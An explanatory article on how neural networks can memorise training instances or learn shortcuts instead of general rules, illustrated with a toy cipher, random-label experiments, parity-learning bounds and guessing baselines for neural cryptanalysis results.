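# Overfitting as a shortcut in neural networks: how memorised training instances can pass for a learned solution

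## What it means to memorise instead of solve

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers gradually until the program's outputs match a collection of worked examples. The network may learn the general rule behind the examples, or it may store their answers or details peculiar to them, which researchers call memorisation. Tests often fail to distinguish the two because they contain some of the same material as the training examples, so a network that has memorised this material can score as well as one that has learned the rule. A test with only new questions should reveal the difference.

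### A toy cipher under one key

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, with the help of a secret string of bits, the key. Take a toy cipher that works on blocks of 16 bits, enough for two characters of text, with a 16-bit key. It first flips every plaintext bit that stands opposite a 1 in the key (an operation known as exclusive or, written ⊕). It then cuts the result into four groups of four bits and replaces each group according to a public table with sixteen entries. Last, it moves the sixteen bits into a fixed new order. If S stands for the two public steps together, P for the plaintext block, K for the key and C for the ciphertext block, then

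C = S(P ⊕ K), and decryption is P = S⁻¹(C) ⊕ K.

This is a very weak cipher. One plaintext block P₀ and its ciphertext C₀ are enough to compute the key, since K = P₀ ⊕ S⁻¹(C₀). The weakness makes the cipher a useful example because it guarantees that a short, complete solution exists.

Suppose someone encrypts a novel, written only in lower-case letters and spaces, under one key. A network receives a ciphertext block and a matching plaintext-ciphertext pair from elsewhere in the book, and has to output the first block's plaintext. After training, it gets nearly every block right.

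A network that correctly decrypts a novel encrypted in two-character blocks may have learned a table of the ciphertext and plaintext pairs it saw. Twenty-six letters and a space make 27 × 27 = 729 possible blocks, and under one key each block always encrypts to the same ciphertext. A list of 729 entries therefore decrypts the whole novel, and nothing in the list reflects how the cipher works.

The network may instead have learned a rule for this key. The cipher handles its four groups of bits separately, so decrypting under a fixed key only requires undoing the reordering and looking up each group in its own sixteen-entry table, whose entries already include the effect of the key bits. A network that has learned this rule can decrypt blocks that were not in its training data, and it does not need the worked pair to do so.

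A method that works for any key would use the worked pair to calculate the key, K, and then decrypt with it. The claim that the network can break the cipher is true only if the network has learned such a method.

The network may also have learned little more than a bias in the data. In ASCII, the standard code for characters, every lower-case letter and the space have a 0 in the first of their eight bits and a 1 in the third. A network that ignores the ciphertext, outputs those two bits and guesses the other six at random gets five bits in eight right on average, or 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing all eight. This bias could easily explain a modest score that someone has mistaken for a partial break of the cipher, though never a nearly perfect one.

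Four tests distinguish these cases. They require keeping some of the 729 blocks, say a hundred, out of the training data.

| What the network learned | Seen blocks, old key | Withheld blocks, old key | Withheld blocks, new keys | Seen blocks, ciphertexts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of seen pairs | near 100% | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| Rule for this key | near 100% | near 100% | guessing | guessing |
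| Method for any key | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% | guessing |
| Bias in the data | guessing | guessing | guessing | guessing |

Shuffling means giving the network ciphertexts that belong to other plaintexts. If its score does not change, the network was not using the ciphertext. The test with new keys needs many keys. A network that applies the rule for K to a message encrypted under another key K′ outputs P ⊕ K ⊕ K′, which matches the plaintext P wherever the two keys agree. On average that is half the bits, but a single new key that shares twelve of its sixteen bits with the old one would give 75% accuracy and look like partial success.

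Experiments on ciphers differ in which of these outcomes they aim for. Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, describe imitating a cipher from random samples as an attack on a single secret key, so even complete success would yield a rule for that key only. *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019) also has networks mimic ciphers by predicting ciphertexts from plaintexts, and reports a match rate of around 50% on a large test set whenever the network learns nothing useful. One experiment in *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) aims for the more general outcome. The network receives plaintext and ciphertext and has to output the keyphrase. This task is easy for the Vigenère cipher, which shifts letters along the alphabet by amounts that a keyword sets, because once the keyword's length is known, the network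 only has to measure the shifts.

### The terms

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets out the usual vocabulary. The training set consists of the examples that the network sees while its parameters change, and the test set of examples that it has not seen. If θ stands for all the parameters together, the network computes a function f_θ from inputs x to outputs y. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. For n training examples a common form is

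L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)),

where ℓ is the penalty for a single example, such as the number of wrong bits in a block.

Nothing in this formula refers to keys or rules. The table of 729 entries, the rule for the one key, and the method for any key all give the correct output for every training pair from the encrypted novel, so all three have a loss of zero. A large network probably also has enough capacity to store the table, since large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

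The intended function is the general rule the network is meant to compute, which here is decryption under any key with the help of a worked pair. An instance is either a single example or a particular object that a group of examples shares. In the novel, each block is an instance, and so is the key, which every example in the data shares.

Freeborn describes memorisation as the rote storage of specific training data, usually marked by overfitting, in which a system learns the noise in its training data and then predicts poorly on new data. He adds that working definitions vary considerably. The encrypted novel contains no noise, and every answer in the training set is correct, so the reference to noise doesn't fit well here. To cover the cipher, memorisation can be defined as storing in the parameters what is true of particular training instances but doesn't help on new ones. The table of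 seen blocks meets this definition, as does the key built into the rule when the new instances use new keys.

### Overfitting and shortcuts

Ordinary overfitting is easier to catch than a shortcut. An overfitted network does well on its training set but badly on new data from the same source, so an ordinary test set exposes the problem. A network that has learned a shortcut does well on both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) places the two failures in a nested scheme of decision rules, where a decision rule is any relationship between input and output that a network might implement.

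Most possible rules do not solve the training data. Overfitting solutions do, but they fail on a test set drawn at random from the same distribution as the training set (an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed"). Shortcuts solve the training data and pass the i.i.d. test, but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data (an out-of-distribution or o.o.d. test). The intended solution solves the training data and passes both tests.

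Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same kind very well. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). Testing on similar pictures can't reveal which rule the network learned, and the network couldn't have determined from the training data that shape was the intended one.

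The encrypted novel has the same gap, because the key never changes in training. A network can therefore fit the examples equally well by calculating the key from the worked pair or by having it built in. In the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, the rule for one key is a shortcut because it works on withheld blocks but fails when the key changes. The network that has learned only the bias in ASCII text is a non-solution because it does not solve even the training set.

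### How stored details become a shortcut

The same table of seen blocks can count as overfitting or as a shortcut, depending on how the network is tested. If the test uses only blocks withheld from training, the network fails, which is a plain case of overfitting. But the natural way to test a network on an encrypted novel is to train on some pages and test on the others, chosen at random. Letter pairs such as "th" and "he" appear on any page of English, so nearly every test block already has an entry in the table, and the network scores close to perfect. The table is then a shortcut, because it passes an i.i.d. test and fails only under changed conditions.

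An experiment with a real cipher shows the same switch. *A Machine Learning-Based Framework for Assessing Cryptographic Indistinguishability of Lightweight Block Ciphers* (2024) reports on models that had to distinguish ciphertexts of Speck32/64, a compact cipher with 32-bit blocks. The experimenters limited the encryption's random starting value, which reduced the possible ciphertexts for a given message from about four billion to about 65,536. When the training data held many deliberate duplicates, accuracy reached nearly 99%. With a limited number of unique ciphertext pairs and no heavy duplication, accuracy on unseen pairs dropped to about 50%, the level of random guessing. The models still correctly classified pairs that exactly matched training examples, which shows that they relied on memorised pairs and had not learned a general way to distinguish the ciphertexts.

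The shared instance can be something other than a repeated input, such as the hospital an X-ray scan came from. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. That rate was the stored detail, and the token let the network retrieve it.

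### New in what respect

A claim that a network generalises is incomplete unless it specifies what is new in the test. A network that has learned the rule for one key generalises to new blocks under that key, but not to new keys. New blocks can also differ in kind from the training blocks. The codes for lower-case letters and the space begin with only three of the sixteen possible four-bit groups, so two of the network's four small tables each get examples for only three of their sixteen entries. The network could decrypt every withheld pair of letters and still fail on a photograph encrypted under the same key. A test can also use longer inputs, and a network that correctly adds unseen five-digit numbers may or may not add ten-digit ones.

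So a claim that a network has learned a solution must state which new inputs it can handle, such as unseen letter pairs under the training key or any block under any key. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on which inputs it is meant to handle. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution is the intended one lies "in the eye of the beholder". For someone who only wants to read this one novel, the rule for its key is enough, but it becomes a shortcut when somebody presents it as a way to break the cipher.

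The test also has to be solvable. Geirhos and colleagues require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution, which a test on white noise after training on photographs would lack. The worked pair makes the new-key cipher test fair. Without it, no network could determine the right plaintext, because the same ciphertext block stands for different plaintexts under different keys, so failure would not show what the network had learned.

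### When memorising is right

Memorisation is not a fault in itself. Even a perfect solver of the toy cipher must store the public table of sixteen entries, because no rule produces them. This is harmless, since the table is the same for every key. Much of language also has to be memorised. English verbs mostly follow a rule ("jump", "jumped"), but "went" has to be learned by heart, as does the name of France's capital.

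Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, turn this mixture into a problem they can solve mathematically. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of w⋆·x/√d, where the hidden weights w⋆ are the same for all examples; with probability ε, the label is a "fact", either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner sees n labelled examples but is not told which labels are facts. The memorisation error is the share of training facts the learner gets wrong, and the generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which its prediction differs from the rule.

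To the learner, facts with coin-toss labels are indistinguishable from label errors, as if someone had flipped each correct label with probability ε/2. They differ from noise only in that the evaluator wants the network to recall them. An evaluator who measures only the generalisation error treats these labels as mistakes, while one who also measures the error in recalling facts expects the same network to generalise and memorise.

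Whether a learner can both learn the rule and memorise the facts depends on its type. A linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, cannot do both. If it found the rule's exact weights, it would get half the facts wrong, because the facts have nothing to do with the rule. Adjusting a penalty on large weights changes how closely the model fits its training data, but no setting makes the errors on both the rule and the facts reasonably low.

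Kernel methods, which label a new input by its similarity to all the training inputs, can store more facts. With a non-linear measure of similarity, they can store every fact once the penalty shrinks towards zero. For the version that minimises squared error, Farné and colleagues prove that the right balance between the linear and non-linear parts of the similarity measure gives both perfect recall and the lowest generalisation error this kind of learner can reach. When one label in ten is a fact and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, that error is 0.2084, against 0.2008 for the best possible predictor of any kind. For the hinge loss, another common choice, the optimum for recall and the optimum for generalisation are close but not identical.

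The next experiment tested trained networks on photographs. Cats had the label +1 and dogs −1, while 1,228 cars among the 6,144 training images had random labels. When the network's features stayed at their random starting values, the final layer that best told new cats from new dogs got the assigned labels wrong for a substantial share of the cars. When the features came from a trained four-layer network, the final layer with the fewest cat-and-dog errors still gave every car its assigned label. The experiment doesn't show how training produces such features, and the paper doesn't attribute the result to depth alone. But the result does show that memorising some of the training data doesn't prove a network failed to learn the rule.

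## Estimating what a network could learn before training it

Before training a network, researchers can often use arithmetic to rule out one explanation of a high test score. If the network has far too few parameters to store the answers needed for the test, it can't score well by looking them up. If gradient-based training has no practical way of finding the rule, or if finding it would break a cipher that cryptographers trust, a good score more likely comes from a leak between training and test data.

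### Fitting labels that mean nothing

One way to test whether a network can memorise its training data is to remove everything else it could learn. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, did this with CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They replaced every training label with a class chosen at random, kept these labels fixed throughout training, and did not change the training settings. The networks in the table had no explicit safeguards against overfitting.

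| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (image network) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet (image network) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

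The networks trained on random labels did no better on new photographs than guessing, which scores 10% with ten classes. They still reproduced all or nearly all of the 50,000 training labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.20% of the random labels but scored 0.11% on the test set, where guessing scores 0.1%. The same network scored 59.80% on the test set when trained on the true labels.

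The networks could also fit images of pure noise. They began to fit these sooner than photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, stopped the small Alexnet from fitting random labels but did not stop the other three networks.

Near-perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the random-label experiment to argue against a traditional account of why large networks generalise, in which they effectively choose from a small set of simple functions. A network restricted in that way would have made many training errors on random labels. But the experiment shows only that a network could memorise data with true labels, not that it does.

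Zhang and colleagues also prove that a fairly small network can store any labels whatever. For n different inputs of d numbers each, 2n + d weights are enough. The network first multiplies the d input numbers by d weights and adds up the results, which turns each input into a single number. With suitable weights these numbers all differ, so they have an order x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The network then has n thresholds, placed so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ, and outputs

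c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(x − bⱼ, 0).

A term is zero until x passes its threshold, so only the first term affects the output for x₁, only the first two affect the output for x₂, and so on. We can therefore choose w₁ to give the first label, then w₂ to give the second without changing the first, and continue through the remaining labels. For the points 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0 and 1, and thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the weights are 2, −6 and 10.

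For the 50,000 photographs, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of what the networks in the table had. Between the stored points the function zigzags, and its value there is unrelated to what the photographs show. The proof covers what a network can represent if its weights are exact numbers, but not whether training would find those weights or how much a weight of limited precision can hold.

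### Counting in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model stores during training. They trained small GPT-2-style language models on sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text a model processes), each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are random, the sequences have no patterns that would let them be written in fewer bits. The trained model assigns a probability to each token, and the better its predictions, the fewer bits someone with access to the model would need to write the sequence down. The total number of bits saved across the training set is the amount memorised.

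The amount of information a model memorises rises with the number of training sequences, then levels off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25.1 million bits, the content of about 35,700 sequences. Across models, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added little. The figure usually quoted is 3.6 bits per parameter.

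This figure comes from models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, trained for a million steps. Individual results at 16 bits ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. The figure is a lower bound, because a better training method might store more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites it alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, measured using made-up facts. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got only 0.785 for small two-layer Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on random labels. These estimates are so far apart that the method gives only an order of magnitude.

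If there are n examples and each answer is one of V equally likely possibilities, storing the answers takes n log₂ V bits. The network doesn't have to store the inputs, because it only needs to tell them apart.

| What the network would store | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 0.785 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million one-bit labels | 10 million | 2.8 million | 12.7 million |
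| All products of two three-digit numbers | 16.1 million | 4.5 million | 20.6 million |
| Full table of a cipher with 128-bit blocks, one key | 4.4 × 10⁴⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁴⁰ |

Cryptographic experiments often use one-bit labels, for instance when a network has to classify a ciphertext as real or random. A network with 13 million parameters could probably store ten million such labels. A network with 100,000 parameters could hold only about 360,000 bits at the higher rate. By spreading these bits over all ten million labels, it could reach a training accuracy of about 61% by memorisation alone. If it reaches 99%, it has almost certainly found some regularity.

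There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers. Storing each answer as an arbitrary number of up to six digits takes 19.9 bits. This is the worst case, which is the relevant one for judging whether a network could memorise the whole table. A network that used a × b = b × a would need only half as much storage, and one that learned the rule for multiplication would need far less. A language model with billions of parameters has room for the full table many times over, so correct three-digit products don't show that it can multiply.

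By contrast, no network could memorise the cipher's full table, because a 128-bit block can take 2¹²⁸ values and no physical device could store an output for each. Ten million plaintext-ciphertext pairs would fit into a network with about 360 million parameters, but they cover only about three parts in 10³² of the table, so a fresh random block will practically never be among them. A network that decrypted such blocks would have to be doing something other than looking them up. A network that decrypted the toy cipher from the encrypted novel could still be using lookup, because the full table of 2¹⁶ blocks takes about a million bits, or 291,000 parameters at the higher rate, and the list of 729 letter pairs takes 3,240.

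A table that doesn't fit is no argument against the rule, though. The 128-bit cipher itself is a short program with a short key.

A network with enough capacity to memorise its training answers does not necessarily do so. Song and Ye trained Transformers on half of all possible problems in division modulo a prime, where only the remainder counts. They compared the time a network took to do well on the withheld half with the time an equally large network took to fit the same amount of random labels. Smaller networks learned the division faster than their counterparts fitted the random labels, even when their estimated capacity was well above what memorising the answers required.

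How long memorising took depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. It took roughly 12e^(11.1f) passes through the training data, or 37 passes at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. Larger networks therefore memorised sooner on this task, and above a certain size they fitted the training problems before they could solve new ones. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that with larger datasets generalisation began only once the data exceeded the model's capacity, so whether a network memorises or generalises first seems to depend on the task as well as on its size.

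### What the gradient reveals about a parity

A network can have enough parameters to represent the intended function and still never learn it. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This can only work if the gradient depends on the function to be learned.

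Parity is the standard example where it hardly does. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of d bits. The label is −1 if an odd number of the chosen bits equal 1, and +1 otherwise. If v is the string with a 1 at every chosen position and a 0 elsewhere, the label of an input x is h(x) = (−1)^(v·x), where v·x counts the ones at the chosen positions. Each position is either chosen or not, so there are 2ᵈ possible parities.

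In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) drew such a parity at random and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units, wide enough to represent any such parity. Learning became harder as the number of bits, d, grew. At around 30 bits, the network still did no better than guessing after what they call reasonable time.

Two different parities, h and h′, agree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one position belongs to one parity and not the other, and flipping the bit there changes only one of the two labels. This pairs every input on which they agree with one on which they disagree, so the average of h(x)h′(x) over all inputs is zero. Mathematicians call such functions orthogonal, because they behave like axes at right angles.

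Now let p(x) be the network's output and take the squared loss, averaged over all inputs:

F(w) = E[½(p(x) − h(x))²].

Let gⱼ(x) be the rate at which the output for x changes with the parameter wⱼ. The entry of the gradient for this parameter is

E[p(x)gⱼ(x)] − E[h(x)gⱼ(x)].

Only the second term depends on the secret parity, and it measures how strongly h correlates with gⱼ.

A single function can't correlate strongly with many orthogonal ones. The 2ᵈ parities are like the axes of a space with 2ᵈ dimensions, and gⱼ is like an arrow in that space. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its components along all the axes add up to the square of its length:

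Σₕ E[h(x)gⱼ(x)]² = E[gⱼ(x)²].

The average of these squares over the 2ᵈ parities is therefore E[gⱼ(x)²]/2ᵈ. Let G² be an upper limit for the sum of E[gⱼ(x)²] over all parameters. Adding up the averages for all parameters gives at most G²/2ᵈ. This is the mean squared distance of the gradient from a point that doesn't depend on the target. The variance is the mean squared distance from the average gradient, which can't be larger, so

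Var(∇F) ≤ G²/2ᵈ.

G depends on the network and its current parameter values, but not on the secret parity. A bigger network may have a larger G, but each additional input bit halves the bound. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same result for a common family of classification losses.

The square root of the variance measures how much the gradient typically differs from one target to another. For 30 bits it is at most G/32,768. For 128 bits it is at most G divided by about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, far below the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic for a gradient of size G. So two networks that start with the same parameters but train on different parities would take practically the same steps and end with practically the same parameters. Making the network deeper doesn't help, because the argument applies to any network design.

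The random choice of the parity matters because a designer who knows in advance that the target is the parity of all the bits can pick a network that suits it. A known recurrent design learns that parity. Success on one fixed parity is therefore no evidence that the network can find a secret one.

The bound also does not rule out memorising, because it applies to the average over all 2ᵈ inputs, while a network may train on only n of them. Each training example contributes h(xᵢ)g(xᵢ) to the gradient, where g collects all the gⱼ. These contributions point in largely unrelated directions, so their average is roughly G/√n in size. With 10,000 examples this is G/100, more than 300 times the largest typical difference that a 30-bit target makes to the full average. Following this training gradient lowers the loss on those 10,000 strings but barely lowers it on the others.

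A randomly chosen parity labels any two different inputs independently, like two coin tosses, as long as each input contains at least one 1. The training labels therefore look much like the random labels of Zhang and colleagues, and a large enough network can presumably fit them in the same way. It would then score close to 100% in training and 50% on new strings.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) extends the bound to other families of functions in which a randomly chosen member gives nearly independent outputs on any two inputs. These include learning with errors, a problem that recent encryption standards rely on. Takhanov's bound has two main parts. The first measures how far the family departs from this independence, and the second is the square root of the probability that two randomly drawn inputs are the same.

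That second part depends on the choice of inputs. It is 1/256 for random 16-bit blocks, 1/27 for 729 equally common letter pairs, and larger still for real English, where some pairs are much more common than others. A larger value weakens the bound, though this doesn't mean that training will succeed. We can therefore infer little about how a network will do on text from its failure on random inputs, or about how it will do on random inputs from its success on text.

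### Ways around the bound

Parity is an easy problem for other methods. Each example gives an equation for the unknown bits of v in arithmetic modulo 2. For example, if the input 101 has an odd number of ones at the chosen positions, then v₁ + v₃ = 1. Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to remove unknowns, solves the system quickly. For 30 bits, 50 random examples are enough. A wrong parity matches each example with probability one half, so it matches all 50 with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. There are fewer than 2³⁰ wrong parities, so the chance that any of them matches all 50 examples is below one in a million.

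The method needs correct labels because an error in one label spreads to every equation that uses it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers believe noisy parities are hard for every method, even when there is very little noise and the parity uses few positions. Without noise, the difficulty comes from learning by gradient rather than from the problem itself.

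*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) argues that the bound is incomplete even for gradient methods, because it doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent fails. This common variant computes each gradient from one or a few examples instead of averaging over all of them, and a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from such gradients.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove the objection formally in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They show that a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent, with one example per step, can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, provided that the network starts from specially constructed parameters. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The starting parameters don't depend on the secret function. They make training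 emulate the efficient algorithm, which for parity could be Gaussian elimination.

With large batches and some noise in the gradients, no choice of starting parameters rescues the network. For m examples per step and noise of size σ, Abbe and Sandon show that the error on a random parity is at least

½ − (J/σ)(1/m + 2⁻ᵈ)^(1/4),

where J adds up the sizes of the gradients that the same network would meet on random labels. When m and d are both very large, the second term becomes negligible and the network can only guess. When m = 1, the bracket exceeds 1 and the formula normally excludes nothing. So the theoretical difference between success and failure is whether the method can still see individual examples. In practice nobody starts training from such a contrived network, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary one to find the parity.

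Ordinary networks can learn parities that involve few bits. Barak and colleagues tried inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four chosen positions. Several kinds of network, with standard random starting parameters, reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials for at least one learning rate. This is consistent with the bound. If the parity is known to involve four of 30 bits, there are only 27,405 candidates, and G²/27,405 is a far stronger signal than G²/2³⁰.

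Memorisation can't explain the results at 30 bits. Even the longest runs with the largest batches drew about 100 million examples from over a billion possible inputs, and the test strings were random. At 10 bits there are only 1,024 possible inputs, so test accuracy alone is much weaker evidence against memorisation.

In most of these runs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly. Barak and colleagues show that the network was making steady progress during the flat part, though neither the loss nor the error showed it. Someone who stops training then could wrongly conclude that the network can't learn the task. But the number of steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with an exponent that rises with the number of chosen positions, and it grew even faster for longer inputs. Training for longer therefore won't be enough to learn a parity of 64 positions out of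 128.

Another way around the bound is to supply the intermediate results. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies parities over half of the d input bits. Suppose d = 8 and the four chosen bits are a, b, c and e. Besides the final answer, the training data contain the parity of a and b and the parity of c and e. The network learns to output these two parities first and then combine them. Each step involves only two earlier values, and the network can easily learn such small functions by gradient descent.

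Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network trained in this way learns the task in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with d. At test time the network must use its own intermediate results, but the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the steps in its computation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit in an experiment with pictures of sloping lines. The label was the parity of the slopes in a group of k pictures. A network trained only on this label stopped making progress as k grew, while one that also received the slope of each line learned quickly.

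However, providing these intermediate results reveals much of the secret. Anyone who writes down the parity of a and b must know that these two positions belong to the chosen set. For a cipher, the intermediate results are the values inside the encryption, which an attacker without the key normally can't supply. A network trained with them may have learned to carry out the cipher, but that isn't evidence that it could have found the key from plaintexts and ciphertexts alone.

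### When a good score would break a cipher

Gaussian elimination can solve parity because parity has a simple algebraic structure. Cryptographers design ciphers to avoid structure that can be exploited this way, and the argument that ciphers are hard to learn covers every efficient method, gradient-based or not. It relies on pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function has a secret key and is easy to compute with that key. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the function's outputs from those of a truly random function, which assigns an independent random output to every input.

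Suppose that a network trains on examples of such a function F under a random key K and then predicts one bit of F's output on unseen inputs with an accuracy of 51%. The same training procedure would serve as a test that tells F from a random function:

1. Take a box that contains either F with a random key or a truly random function, and ask it for the outputs on the training inputs.
2. Train the network on these pairs.
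3. Choose 100,000 new inputs at random and compare the network's predictions with the outputs of the box.
4. If the accuracy is above 50.5%, answer that the box contains F, and otherwise that it contains a random function.

If the box contains a random function, its outputs on new inputs are independent of everything the network has seen, so the expected accuracy is exactly 50%, and the probability of exceeding 50.5% by chance is less than 1%. If the box contains F, the probability that the accuracy falls below 50.5% is also less than 1%. The network would therefore be what cryptographers call a distinguisher, and F would not be pseudorandom. Wies and colleagues use a result of this kind, which goes back to work from the 1980s, to show that for some easily computed functions, every efficient learner's error stays close to one half unless the learner also receives intermediate steps.

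The argument doesn't apply to memorisation, because a network can store the training pairs of a random function just as well as those of F. Its training accuracy therefore can't be used to tell the two functions apart better than chance, so the argument must rely on its predictions on new inputs.

The conclusion assumes that the cipher is pseudorandom, which nobody has proved for any real cipher. People believe it because years of attacks have failed, and the belief applies to full-strength ciphers, not to the shortened or simplified versions used in most experiments with networks. The conclusion also assumes that the total effort, including the number of examples and the computation spent on training, stays within what the security claim covers. A network that succeeded only with as much work as trying every key would not contradict that claim.

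The key must be random, and the network must have no other source of information about it or about the test answers. The network must therefore not be built with knowledge of the key, and the test inputs must not also occur in training. The outputs must also not be partly predictable without the cipher, as they are when the network has to recover English text, because some bits of the character codes are fixed.

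Block ciphers also need a correction, because under one key they never give the same output for two different inputs, whereas a random function may. A learner can therefore rule out outputs it has already seen. With ten million 128-bit blocks, the advantage is around 10⁻²⁵. With the toy cipher's 16-bit blocks it can be large, because a learner that has seen all but one of the 65,536 input-output pairs can work out the last output by elimination.

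If a network appears to predict a full-strength cipher on new inputs, it is far more likely that one of these conditions doesn't hold than that the network has done what specialists have failed to do. It therefore makes sense to check for repeated inputs, a reused key or a biased answer before concluding that the network has found an attack.

### Attackers that see only gradients

The argument from pseudorandom functions applies to all efficient attackers, so it doesn't settle whether those that use gradients are weaker than the rest. A traditional codebreaker can examine each plaintext-ciphertext pair separately, but a training procedure receives only gradients averaged over the samples. *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (Shafran, Malach and colleagues, 2024) shows that in principle this is not a serious handicap, although the result on parity suggests that it could be.

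In this setting, the attacker can choose any differentiable model and loss function, and receives the exact gradient averaged over a finite set of samples. The attacker can use queries that reveal whether zero, one or several samples begin with a given string of bits. It starts with short strings, drops those that match no sample and extends those that match several. Once it has recovered every sample this way, it can run any traditional attack on them. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of samples times their length in bits.

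Another construction achieves this with plain gradient descent. The attacker chooses the model, the loss and the starting parameters, then sees only the final parameters. This result is consistent with the bound for parities, because that bound concerns an average over all possible inputs. An exact average over a finite list still contains the individual examples, and a suitable model can separate them.

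This removes a theoretical objection to attacking ciphers with neural networks, but it doesn't make such attacks stronger. The constructed attacker succeeds only where a traditional attack already exists, and its models and losses are nothing like those people use in practice. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether the result holds with noisy gradients or ordinary losses such as squared error. For parity, noise combined with large batches was enough to make learning impossible.

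## Working out what guessing would score on a cipher

To judge an accuracy of 60% on a cipher, we need the guessing baseline, which is the score a network could reach without learning anything about how the cipher works. We can calculate this baseline with arithmetic alone, and it changes how we should interpret several published results.

### Whole blocks and single bits

Researchers can count a prediction as correct only if the whole output block is right, or they can score each bit separately. A random guess at a 64-bit block has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being entirely right, but it gets half the bits right on average. Most of the published scores below are per bit.

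A network that gets 60% of the bits right may have learned very little. If it copies 13 of the 64 output bits correctly and guesses the other 51 at random, it averages 38.5 correct bits, or 60%. The probability that it gets a whole block right is 2⁻⁵¹. If each bit instead has an independent 60% chance of being right, that probability is 0.6⁶⁴, about six in 10¹⁵.

Bellini and colleagues describe another measure, the share of blocks in which at least a given number of bits are right. In their example, an algorithm guesses 00 and 10 when the answers are 01 and 11. It scores 0% if the whole block must be right, but 100% if one correct bit is enough. Two of the four bits match, so it scores 50% per bit, although the paper gives 3/4.

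Some outputs are easier to guess than others. Suppose the i-th of n output bits equals 1 with probability pᵢ. The best constant guess is always the more common value, so the baseline per bit is

B = (1/n) Σᵢ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ).

The baseline for guessing is 50% for well-scrambled ciphertext and higher for text, as with the encrypted novel. Bits that the cipher copies unchanged from its input raise the baseline further, because a network can get them right without learning anything about the scrambling.

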